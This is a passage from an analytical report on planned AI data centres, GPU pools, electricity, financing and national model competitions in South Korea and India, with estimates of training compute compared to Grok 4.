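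GS chose Donghae partly for its abundant electricity. East coast power stations can generate more electricity than existing lines can carry to the Seoul region, so a large user nearby needs much less new transmission. An underground cable will connect the campus to a nearby substation. GS has not said which plants will supply the power, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). GS has signed memoranda with LS Electric, Posco, LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies on equipment, design and operation, but these are not orders for GPUs.

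### Naver at Sejong

Naver could have large numbers of new GPUs running sooner, because it is expanding the existing Gak Sejong data centre in the city of Sejong. It plans to bring 55 MW online in the first half of 2027 and to reach 100 MW later that year and 200 MW in 2028, according to Digital Today.

The first 55 MW could power about 10,800 Rubin GPUs. If Naver connected them all in one cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 100 days. It could start the run a year before Noetra's cluster in Japan opens, which is the earliest possible start for any announced project in either country. However, NVIDIA (2026) expects the 200 MW site to contain both Rubin and Blackwell GPUs and to serve many customers. If Naver filled the first 55 MW with Blackwells, the same run would take six to eight months.

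NVIDIA equates 200 MW with roughly 100,000 GPUs, or 2 kW each, which is less than half of Noetra's 5.1 kW. It may be counting the two large pieces of silicon in each Rubin as separate GPUs, as it has done before. If so, the site would hold about 50,000 Rubins at 4 kW each, much closer to the figures for other sites. At Noetra's 5.1 kW per GPU, it would hold about 39,000.

The government's target for 2029 includes a gigawatt from Naver, but Naver treats the gigawatt as a long-term goal. According to Digital Today, a gigawatt is about four times the maximum capacity of Naver's Gak Sejong data centre. Naver would therefore need a very large extension or a second site.

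### SK at Ulsan and elsewhere

SK Group has the largest share of the plan, but its details are the least settled. In July its mobile phone company, SK Telecom, announced plans for up to 2 GW of NVIDIA Rubin systems, with the first part due to open in 2027. Kan and colleagues say SK has "committed" to these 2 GW, but according to NVIDIA (2026), SK and NVIDIA signed letters of intent, which don't oblige SK to buy any chips.

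SK Telecom also signed a preliminary agreement with Anthropic for a gigawatt-scale data centre and plans to extend its work with Amazon beyond the site they are building at Ulsan, as 박 (2026) reported in *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대*. These projects may overlap, so adding up their gigawatts could count the same buildings twice.

The 2027 date is also doubtful, because SK Telecom's part of the 260,000-GPU plan is not due to start service until 2029. The two projects may be separate, or the 2027 opening may be very small.

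Kan and colleagues had identified three active sites totalling 4.4 GW by September. If two of them are Naver's full 1 GW and the whole of Donghae, SK had only 1 GW active of the 5 GW it is supposed to build by 2029.

### How much the companies have scheduled

The table shows how many Rubin GPUs each stage could hold at 5.1 kW per GPU. The last two columns assume that every GPU belongs to one cluster, which no company has promised.

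| Stage | Status in late 2026 | Opening date | Rubin GPUs | 100-day capacity (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, first 55 MW | Planned | First half of 2027 | 10,800 | 4.9×10^26 | 1 |
| Naver, 200 MW | Planned, financing not final | 2028 | 39,000 | 1.8×10^27 | 3.6 |
| GS, first 100 MW | Under construction | Second quarter of 2028 | 19,600 | 8.9×10^26 | 1.8 |
| GS, first phase of 1.2 GW | Under construction | 2029 | 235,000 | 1.1×10^28 | 21 |
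| SK Telecom, up to 2 GW | Letters of intent | First part in 2027, no completion date | 392,000 | 1.8×10^28 | 36 |

GS's first phase and Naver's 200 MW are the only large stages with completion dates before 2030. Together they come to 1.4 GW, a sixth of the 8.4 GW target. Adding all of SK Telecom's 2 GW raises the total to 3.4 GW, or 40 per cent. GS has given no date for its second phase, although the government counts it towards 2029.

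### Finding the electricity

The government expects the megaprojects to add about 38 GW of demand and 260 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, more than 40 per cent of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025 (이, 2026, *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다*). Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the university KAIST, puts the demand from chip factories and data centres at 39.7 GW and 348 TWh, or 58 per cent. He gave this estimate at a forum hosted by an opposition lawmaker (박, 2026, *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요*).

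The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Jeong's annual total is based on every factory and data centre drawing full power all year, while the government's implies an average of 78 per cent. Data centres often run below full power, so the government's assumption seems more realistic.

Most of this demand comes later or from chip factories. Running at an average of 78 per cent of capacity, the 8.4 GW of data centres would use about 57 TWh a year, a tenth of the country's current generation. Donghae's first phase would need less than 2 per cent of current generation even if it ran at full capacity all year.

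Little new supply from nuclear or gas can arrive by 2029. Jeong estimates that reactors started now would open between 2032 and 2035, and he says a shortage of gas turbines rules out a quick expansion of gas power. Nam (2026), in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*, is also doubtful about new reactors for the planned chip cluster in the southwest. Jung (2026) reported in *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy* that the climate ministry wants to bring forward its goal of 100 GW of renewable capacity, add storage and build transmission lines before the demand arrives. Solar farms can open faster than reactors, but they don't generate power at night, when data centres still need it.

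The first large data centres will therefore rely mainly on existing power stations, which favours Donghae over sites that must wait for new lines. The government was planning a transmission route along the west coast to carry power from the southwestern Honam region to the Seoul area, but the megaprojects add 6.3 GW of demand in Honam itself. The government still plans to build the first section of the route on schedule but may revise parts of the rest, according to Segye Ilbo's *'메가 프로젝트'에 전력수요 지각변동* (2026).

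Data centres will also have to compete with chip factories for power. James points out that the chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul, needs about a quarter as much electricity as the capital and generates almost none locally. A senior official dismissed similar doubts about the Honam chip cluster's supply in The Korea Times' *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan* (2026). But if power runs short, a ministry would probably protect chip exports before a data centre with no confirmed customers.

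### Local opposition and past delays

South Korean residents have stopped or delayed data centres and power lines before. Naver dropped plans for a data centre in Yongin in 2019 after local protests and chose Sejong instead, where it opened Gak Sejong in 2023. Protesters in Miryang, in the southeast, delayed a high-voltage line for years.

GS has tried to avoid such a dispute. It rerouted its underground cable around a traditional market after hearing from residents, and it set up a joint council with the city. It expects the first phase to create about 1,000 direct and indirect jobs once it is running, which is a small number for a ₩15 trillion investment. The new law can speed up official decisions, but towns may still oppose transmission lines.

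The government's own record is mixed as well, since its much smaller centre at Haenam is running about a year late.

### Whether there is enough demand

Many Korean critics doubt that anyone will rent all this capacity. *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부* (김, 2026) reports experts' concern that most of the projects have no confirmed demand, and its headline quotes a claim that half of it is inflated. According to Bizhankook, other critics argue that South Korea is trying to attract data centres just as the United States and other rich countries start to restrain them.

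Restrictions in the United States could help South Korea, because American companies that can't build data centres at home may rent computing abroad. SK's letter of intent with Anthropic is weak evidence of such interest. The critics have a better case against the 18.4 GW planned for 2035, since nobody can know how much computing the world will want to rent in South Korea by then.

Kan and colleagues think the companies can meet the timetable, citing favourable regulation and Lee's personal commitment. Both should speed up permits and construction, but neither provides electricity or customers. Those who doubt there will be enough electricity mostly cite national totals that include chip factories. On the present evidence, Donghae's first phase looks achievable by 2029 or 2030, but 8.4 GW by 2029 looks unlikely.

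### How the companies would pay

GS needs ₩15 trillion (about $11 billion) for the buildings in its first phase and ₩30 trillion for those in both phases. It expects the campus to cost up to ₩120 trillion with GPUs and memory. That leaves about ₩45 trillion per phase for hardware, or ₩191 million for each of 235,000 Rubins. In 2026, the government paid an average of ₩214 million per GPU for a purchase made up mostly of B300s, which are cheaper than Rubins. Even with a bulk discount, ₩45 trillion may not be enough to fill the phase with Rubins. GS may instead expect tenants to bring their own chips, in which case it would own the buildings but have little control over what runs in them.

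Naver's 200 MW has more definite backers, but the money is not yet secure. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, has signed a nonbinding agreement to provide up to $9 billion. Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion in exchange for 4.5 per cent of Naver, according to *Naver Makes a $10 Billion Bet on AI Infrastructure* (Lee, 2026). Nvidia will pay only if Naver first secures at least $9 billion in committed financing from other sources. At Huang's prices, a full gigawatt would cost at least six times Naver's 2025 sales, so Naver couldn't build it without far more outside money.

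SK would need roughly ₩330 trillion for its first 5 GW, based on Chey's estimate for all 15 GW. Its July agreement with Nvidia is supposed to be worth more than $500 billion, but that total covers more than Korean data centres. Two gigawatts would cost about $100 billion to $120 billion at Huang's prices, and most of the rest is presumably memory that Nvidia would buy from SK Hynix, the group's chip company.

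Those memory sales could fund a lot of construction if SK can move the money between its companies. SK Hynix and SK Telecom are separately listed companies, and investors who bought shares in a memory maker may object to paying for another company's data centres. Kan and colleagues also warn that South Korea's AI ambitions may conflict with the interests of SK Hynix's and Samsung's shareholders.

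### Donghae's first phase and the frontier

If GS filled the first phase with Rubins, it could perform 1.07×10^28 FLOP in 100 days (235,000 chips × 17.5×10^15 FLOP per second × 30 per cent efficiency × 8.64 million seconds). That is 21 times Grok 4's training compute and about three and a half times 3×10^27 FLOP, the top of the estimated range for the largest training run finished in 2026. At 20 per cent efficiency, the total would still be 7.1×10^27 FLOP.

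By comparison, the largest American site should be able to do about 3.0×10^28 FLOP in 100 days at the end of 2028. If the largest site's capacity grows 1.6-fold in 2029, as projected for 2028, it will reach 4.7×10^28 by the end of the year. If it grows 3.3-fold, the recent annual rate, it will reach 9.9×10^28. Donghae's first phase would then have between 11 and 23 per cent of the largest American site's capacity. GS could install newer chips than Rubin by 2029, but so could the American labs.

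Extending the training run to nine months would narrow the gap, because the phase could then perform 2.9×10^28 FLOP, almost as much as the largest American site could perform in 100 days at the end of 2028. But the model would be finished in 2030 at the earliest, and the frontier would probably have advanced again by then.

These figures also depend on GS connecting its 700 MW and 500 MW sites with a fast network. The 700 MW site alone could hold about 137,000 Rubin GPUs and perform 6.2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4.

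GS doesn't train large language models, so a Korean developer would have to rent the cluster. Renting 235,000 GPUs for 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion at $4 per GPU-hour, which is a low price for a Rubin. That is more than six times the budget of the government's national model competition, and it doesn't include the cost of experiments.

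## India's shared GPU pool and the private sites beside it

Japan pays part of what companies spend on GPUs, and South Korea's government buys them. In India, private companies buy and run most of the national pool's GPUs without a purchase subsidy, the government sets hourly prices by tender, and the IndiaAI Mission pays part of each user's bill. By March 2026, companies had offered 38,231 chips on these terms, but only about a fifth were in use. Nothing in the pool could come close to repeating Grok 4's training run within a few months, but two private projects planned for 2027, in Hyderabad and Delhi, could repeat it in that time.

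### How India sets the price of a GPU-hour

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) opened its first tender in August 2024. Nineteen companies applied, ten passed the technical review, and each quoted hourly prices for the chips it wanted to supply. The lowest bidder for each type of chip won approval first, and the others could supply that type only by matching its price, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Approval lasts three years, with a possible fourth.

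The companies carry the risk that nobody will rent their chips. Yotta Data Services, the largest supplier, said the government had chosen to "empower service providers to take on the investment risks", according to *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission* in Outlook Business.

Universities, researchers, startups, small companies and public bodies can apply for GPU time through an online portal. The Mission pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. Teams building foundation models can get a full subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

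The table gives the lowest bids from January 2025 in rupees per hour. The H100 and H200 prices are for the versions with the fastest links to other GPUs.

| Chip | On demand | Booked for 12 months | 12-month price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 185 | 111 |
| Nvidia H100 | 170 | 130 | 78 |
| Nvidia H200 | 140 | 100 | 60 |
| Nvidia L40S | 75 | 50 | 30 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 38 | 23 |
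| Nvidia L4 | 50 | 25 | 15 |

The H200 cost less than the older H100 because one company, NxtGen, bid a very low price for it. In the second round, the on-demand price of the H100 fell to ₹153 and the B200 was priced at ₹323, according to veda.ng, a website that compiles parliamentary and press figures on the Mission.

Ministers usually quote a much lower price, about ₹65 ($0.67) per GPU-hour. According to veda.ng, this is close to the tender price of entry-level chips. The ministers' figure is probably an average after the subsidy, since a 40 per cent subsidy would reduce the average bid of about ₹115 to ₹69. An on-demand H100 would cost about ₹92 per hour after the subsidy.

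Even without a subsidy, the government could afford a very large training run at these prices. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about 234 million H100-hours. At ₹130 an hour, that would cost around ₹3,000 crore ($314 million), less than a third of the Mission's budget. But finishing in 100 days would take 97,000 H100s in one cluster, and the whole pool has fewer than half that many chips of all kinds.

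### What is in the pool

In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The second round took the total past 34,000 in May 2025, according to the government's announcement in Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A third round added 3,850 chips, including 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* lists them by supplier.

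Yotta supplied about half of the chips approved by July 2025 (nearly 17,000 of 34,333), according to the business newspaper Mint. The table's figures for E2E Networks and Cyfuture come from Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

| Provider | Chips offered | Known types |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta | Nearly 17,000 | 8,192 H100s and 1,024 L40S in the first round |
| Sify | 2,500 (third round) | 1,000 TPUs, 800 H200s, 700 L4s |
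| Locuz | 1,300 (third round) | H100s |
| E2E Networks | 1,256 | 700 H100s, 256 H200s, 100 each of A100, L40S and L4 |
| Cyfuture | 1,184 | Not given |
| Ishan Infotech | 50 (third round) | TPUs |

Most of the remaining roughly 15,000 GPUs belong to other approved companies, including Jio Platforms (part of Reliance), Tata Communications, CtrlS and NxtGen. The pool spans data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

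Companies have offered far more chips than they have installed. In February 2025 the government told parliament that 14,461 of the first 18,693 were in the bidders' data centres (Rajya Sabha, 2025). By June the number offered had almost doubled, but the number installed had risen only to a little over 17,000. Jio and CtrlS had not deployed any of their chips for the Mission. They told officials they had until 7 August to do so, six months after their letters of intent.

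Junior minister Jitin Prasada gave parliament the last exact official count, 38,231 GPUs, in March 2026 (*IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). Higher figures have circulated since. A headline in Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) gives 45,000, and Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* cites another publication's count of about 62,000. The portal still listed just over 38,000 in July, so the 62,000 figure may include 20,000 GPUs that the government had promised but not yet added.

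### How much of it people use

By August 2026 the Mission had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, enough to run eight GPUs continuously for about seven months.

If all 38,231 chips ran around the clock, they would supply 335 million hours a year. The sanctioned hours, which built up over more than a year, are therefore less than 3 per cent of one year's supply. On H100s at 30 per cent efficiency, they would amount to 2×10^25 FLOP:

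9.318 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.0×10^15 FLOP per second × 0.30 ≈ 2.0×10^25 FLOP.

All 237 projects together would thus use about 4 per cent of Grok 4's training compute.

The total almost certainly leaves out some of the largest grants. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reported that the startup Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the published total for all projects. Adding Sarvam's hours in full gives around 27 million, still only 8 per cent of what the pool could supply in a year.

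The GPU counts support the same conclusion. The Economic Times, citing a letter from the Mission to its suppliers, reported that the suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. The Mission had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running 7,418 (veda.ng collects the figures). In a year, 7,418 GPUs supply about 65 million GPU-hours, so the 9.3 million sanctioned hours can't account for most of the GPUs in use, but a few grants of Sarvam's size could.

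By this count, users were running 22 per cent of the committed GPUs. Among GPUs already allocated, the share was 59 per cent, slightly higher than the 51.8 per cent in South Korea's public programme, which also covers only allocated GPUs. India's bigger problem was that nearly two-thirds of the committed GPUs had not been allocated to anyone.

TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow installation, slow allocation and users who can't afford their share of the cost. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions says that a seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting a model. He also says that more than 60 per cent of the startups asking for GPUs want them for inference, although training still takes about 80 per cent of the hours.

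Some of the idle chips would be little help in a large training run anyway. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the pool is better suited to inference. The L4 and L40S, for example, lack direct high-speed links between GPUs, as do the RTX PRO cards in South Korea's plan.

Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wants the government to concentrate its subsidized GPUs on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much for frontier models. The Mission has partly done this through its grants to model builders. But of the 190 projects it had approved by March 2026, 78 came from government bodies and 46 from startups and small companies, and few of these are likely to need thousands of GPUs at once.

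### New terms and a smaller expansion

In February 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). In July he again told industry leaders that India would expand its computing capacity, but gave no number or date (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). By October officials were describing a tender for 10,000 GPUs. The target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, which Outlook Respawn mentions, looks out of reach.

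The October plan also changes who carries the risk. Officials told Business Standard that the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as people applied. The government would also encourage companies already in the pool to sell capacity worldwide at commercial prices, because "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Suppliers had asked for this to stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

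Buying five years of time on 10,000 GPUs in advance, or 438 million GPU-hours, would cost about ₹5,000 crore at the average tender price of ₹115 an hour. That is more than the Mission's total computing budget of roughly ₹4,560 crore. If the bidders supply mostly cheap chips such as the Gaudi 2, at ₹57 an hour, the cost would be about ₹2,500 crore.

The Mission had spent far less than that before the change. By 9 February 2026, it had received only ₹401 crore, or 3.9 per cent of its budget, according to veda.ng. Digital India calls the expansion the next phase of the country's AI strategy, but the cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase of the Mission with its own budget.

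Guaranteed purchases would be more useful for a frontier run than subsidies for individual users, because the government would control the time on 10,000 GPUs and could assign all of it to one developer. If the GPUs were Rubins in one cluster, they could perform 4.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training took. But in earlier rounds the ministry divided its orders among many companies and chip types, and the officials' examples were an AMD chip and an Intel one from before 2025.

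### The state's own machine

The government has also ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops for its data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi. If the rating refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for AI systems, the machine is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s or 490 B200s. In 100 days it could do about 5.7×10^24 FLOP, or 1 per cent of Grok 4's training compute. The system is a useful size for government departments with sensitive data, but much too small to train a current large language model.

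India's older public supercomputers add little to its AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the National Supercomputing Mission had installed 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops (Mehta, 2026, *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research*). Supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and much slower than the arithmetic typically used for AI, so the figure understates what these machines could do for AI. Even so, around 1,000 H100s would match all 40 machines at 64 bits.

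### AM Intelligence in Hyderabad

Indian companies are planning clusters much larger than anything in the pool. The firmest order comes from AM Intelligence, part of the renewable energy group Greenko. The order is binding and covers about 9,000 Rubins for a site in Hyderabad, with delivery in the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System*.

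The newspaper writes of 9,000 "systems", but Business Standard reports 9,000 GPUs, which would fill exactly 125 racks of 72. In one cluster, the GPUs would need about 46 MW and could do 4.1×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. They could repeat Grok 4's training in about four months. If delivery and installation go to plan, India could have a cluster capable of that training run as early as Naver's first 55 MW in South Korea, and about a year before Noetra's.

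AM Intelligence wants a gigawatt of AI computing across India, the United States, Finland and Malaysia, and estimates the investment at more than $8 billion. At Huang's price per gigawatt, that sum would pay for 130 to 160 MW, including chips. The rest would depend on money from customers or other investors.

### Yotta's 95,000 GPUs

Yotta's plan is about ten times as large but less certain. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said it was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Rubins and 45,000 GB300s. The Rubins would cost about $7.5 billion with networking, and a new Delhi data centre, D4, would cost another $750 million. Gupta expected the chips to arrive between March and June 2027 and wanted D4 running between May and August.

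D4 is too small for the whole order. Its 120 MW would provide only 1.3 kW for each of the 95,000 GPUs, but a Blackwell needs about 2 kW for the IT equipment alone. The 45,000 GB300s alone would fill the site, and the 50,000 Rubins would need another 255 MW at Noetra's 5.1 kW per chip.

Yotta probably plans to spread the chips over several sites or enlarge D4 later. It could instead be counting each Rubin as two GPUs, as Nvidia may have done for Naver's site in South Korea. The order would then contain 25,000 Rubins, which D4 could almost power if the GB300s went elsewhere. But the price makes this unlikely. At $7.5 billion, 25,000 Rubins would cost $300,000 each, whereas 50,000 would cost $150,000 each, close to the roughly $139,000 per GPU that the South Korean government paid in 2026 for a purchase of mostly B300s.

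If Yotta filled D4 with Rubins, it could hold about 23,500, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 47 days. The cluster would be nearly as large as Noetra's and would open about a year earlier. The projected frontier for mid-2027 is around 1×10^28 FLOP, and D4 would have about a tenth of the capacity needed to match it. A single cluster of all 50,000 Rubins would have a little over a fifth.

In February 2026 Yotta also announced an intermediate project, a $2 billion cluster of 20,736 B300s, mainly near Delhi, which it hoped to open by August. It is unclear how much of this is running. If it is completed and works as one cluster, it could do about 2.4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute used to train Grok 4.

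### Reliance and Larsen & Toubro

Reliance Industries, the oil, retail and telecoms group led by Mukesh Ambani, has more money than Yotta but has published fewer details of its hardware. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Ambani promised ₹10 trillion (then about $110 billion) over seven years for AI and related infrastructure. He said Reliance had begun building gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar, on the west coast, and expected to open more than 120 MW of capacity in the second half of 2026.

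The first 120 MW could hold as many Rubins as Yotta's D4, or about 45,000 Blackwells, but Ambani didn't specify the chip or the number. The whole $110 billion would pay for about two gigawatts of AI data centres at Huang's prices, but some of it will go to energy and networks. Jamnagar is on the list of cities in the national pool, which suggests that Jio has installed some GPUs there, though Jio was one of the two suppliers that had deployed nothing by June 2025.

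Larsen & Toubro, India's largest engineering and construction company, announced a gigawatt-scale venture with Nvidia at the same summit. The parts with definite sizes are much smaller: an expansion to 30 MW in Chennai and a new 40 MW data centre in Mumbai. The Mumbai site could hold about 7,800 Rubin GPUs, as many as South Korea's national centre at Haenam. Nvidia says its Indian partners will reserve capacity for model builders, startups, researchers and other companies, which again implies that each site will serve many customers.

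### What each cluster could train

The table treats each group of chips as one cluster, which the companies have not confirmed in most cases.

| Hardware | Status in late 2026 | 100-day capacity (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| State system at Shastri Park, 1.1 exaflops | Ordered | 5.7×10^24 | 1% |
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s | Allocated from the pool | 2.1×10^25 | 4% |
| Yotta's 8,192 H100s | Offered to the pool | 4.2×10^25 | 8% |
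| Yotta's 20,736 B300s | Due August 2026, extent in service unclear | 2.4×10^26 | 48% |
| AM Intelligence, 9,000 Rubins | Binding order | 4.1×10^26 | 82% |
| Yotta's D4, 23,500 Rubins | Planned for 2027 | 1.1×10^27 | 210% |
| Yotta, all 50,000 Rubins | Order in preparation | 2.3×10^27 | 450% |

Sarvam has received the largest known allocation from the pool of any single Indian developer. Even if all 38,231 chips in the pool were H100s in one hall, they could do only 2.0×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, less than the chips in AM Intelligence's single order could do.

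An efficiency of 30 per cent may be optimistic for the first long runs on new Indian clusters. Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable during month-long pretraining runs, according to NVIDIA, and the processors preparing its data often couldn't keep the GPUs busy. Subbarao told Singh that running computers reliably is harder than building them, and cited past downtime at AIRAWAT, an older public AI supercomputer. At 20 per cent efficiency, AM Intelligence's cluster would need six months to repeat Grok 4's run, and D4 would need 71 days.

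### Electricity and water

India has more than 500 GW of generating capacity, which could easily supply a few large clusters, but getting a reliable connection at a particular site is difficult. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis told Singh that power availability and grid reliability could become as serious a constraint as the shortage of GPUs.

All 95,000 GPUs in Yotta's order would need roughly 370 to 390 MW. In July 2026, NewKerala reported a forecast that India's data centre capacity would quadruple to 6.5 GW by 2030, which implies about 1.6 GW now. Yotta would therefore have to add capacity equal to almost a quarter of India's current total, most of it at sites it has not announced, for chips it expects by June 2027.

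Water use depends on the cooling system. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common industry average, a fully loaded 120 MW site would use about 5 million litres a day. Indian planners allow 135 litres a day for each city resident, so the same amount would supply nearly 40,000 people. Closed liquid cooling uses far less. Nvidia designed its Rubin racks to run on cooling water as warm as 45°C, which lets operators avoid evaporating water for most of the year. But Delhi's hottest afternoons also reach about 45°C, so D4 will probably need some extra cooling when the city is shortest of water and power.

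### Who will pay

Yotta's Rubins and their data centre would cost $8.25 billion, almost eight times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, excluding the 45,000 GB300s. At $4 per GPU-hour, 50,000 Rubins in constant use would earn about $1.75 billion a year. Yotta would need nearly five years of full occupancy to recover the initial cost, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Rubins should rent for more than $4 at first, but prices fall as newer chips appear.

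Current Indian demand can't support that. Lenders will probably want long contracts with large customers before they finance the order, and the most likely customers of that size are foreign. Jay Chandan, chief executive of Yotta's partner Gorilla Technology, has named high capital costs, limited power and dependence on imported chips as the main hurdles to expansion, according to Business Today's *India's AI ambitions need more than data centres and GPUs* (2026).

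The Indian government could also be a customer. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about 26 million hours on Rubin GPUs. At $4 an hour, that would cost $106 million, or roughly ₹1,000 crore, which is a third of the cost on the pool's H100s and a tenth of the Mission's budget. Even at twice the hourly price, the government could afford to rent a cluster for a run of that size in 2027, as long as it booked before foreign tenants took the capacity.

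## What models the three countries have trained so far

Developers in Japan, South Korea and India have all trained large language models from scratch, starting from random parameters instead of adapting an existing model. Their largest training runs with published sizes each used about 7×10^23 to 2×10^24 FLOP, roughly 200 to 700 times less than Grok 4's. South Korea has the strongest results, but its government dropped the startup that built the country's highest-scoring model.

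### South Korea's national competition

Fifteen groups of companies entered the competition that the South Korean government announced in June 2025. In August the science ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared, according to Kan and colleagues. The ministry planned to eliminate teams about every six months and give their resources to the others, until two remained at the end of 2026.

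For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data for all five teams, mostly books, news articles and video. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

Benchmarks counted for 40 per cent of the score, outside experts for 35 and users for 25. In January 2026 NC AI came last, and the ministry also disqualified Naver, whose model used encoders from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into a form the language model can process. Teams could copy foreign designs but had to train every component themselves, a rule the government set only after they had submitted their models. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them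 in at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate the company.

The ministry held an extra selection round to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a startup that the AI software company Moreh spun out in February 2025.

### Why the ministry eliminated Motif

Motif was eliminated in the next round, in August 2026, although its model, Motif 3, scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Motif 3 scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

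The ministry published the top and average scores for each part of the evaluation, and 서 (2026) lists them in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Highest-scoring team | Its points | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif | 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Benchmarks from a Korean state agency | 15 | SK Telecom | 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG | 29.5 | 28.75 |
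| Heads of 49 AI startups | 15 | SK Telecom | 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG | 7.6 | 7.03 |

The scoring formula reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. The experts' scores for the best and worst teams differed by 2.4 points, and the users' scores differed by five. Kan and colleagues say Motif came last with both groups. If so, it could have fallen up to 7.4 points behind on those scores, which is more than it had gained from the index.

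Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, praised Motif's technology but said the company had done somewhat worse on usability and practical application. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that the ministry liked LG's reliability and risk management, SK Telecom's strength in mathematics and Korean and its large commercial deployments, and Upstage's work with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. The ministry also said the teams had agreed to the criteria.

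Some people suspected that developers had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The suspicion did not affect the scores.

Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling". They object that users knew whose model they were testing, which could favour famous companies. They also object that experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact", where a large conglomerate has an obvious advantage. They heard that some experts feared foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, although the competition requires teams to publish their technology.

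The ministry's choice makes sense if it mainly wants models that Korean companies and the public will use soon. It is a poor way to find the team most likely to train a frontier model, since a strong research group can find partners later. Motif filed an objection asking for detailed scores but did not ask to be reinstated, and it was still excluded at the end of September.

By then the ministry had doubts about the competition. The original target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading frontier models. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system from a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. The ministry was considering a separate company to develop a frontier model, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

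In October the South Korean government decided to continue the competition and pursue frontier AI as a separate project. It will choose the final two teams after a third evaluation in February 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다* (2026).

### SK Telecom's two large runs

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. The company pretrained it on about 10 trillion tokens, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The standard formula gives its training compute:

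6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0×10^24 FLOP.

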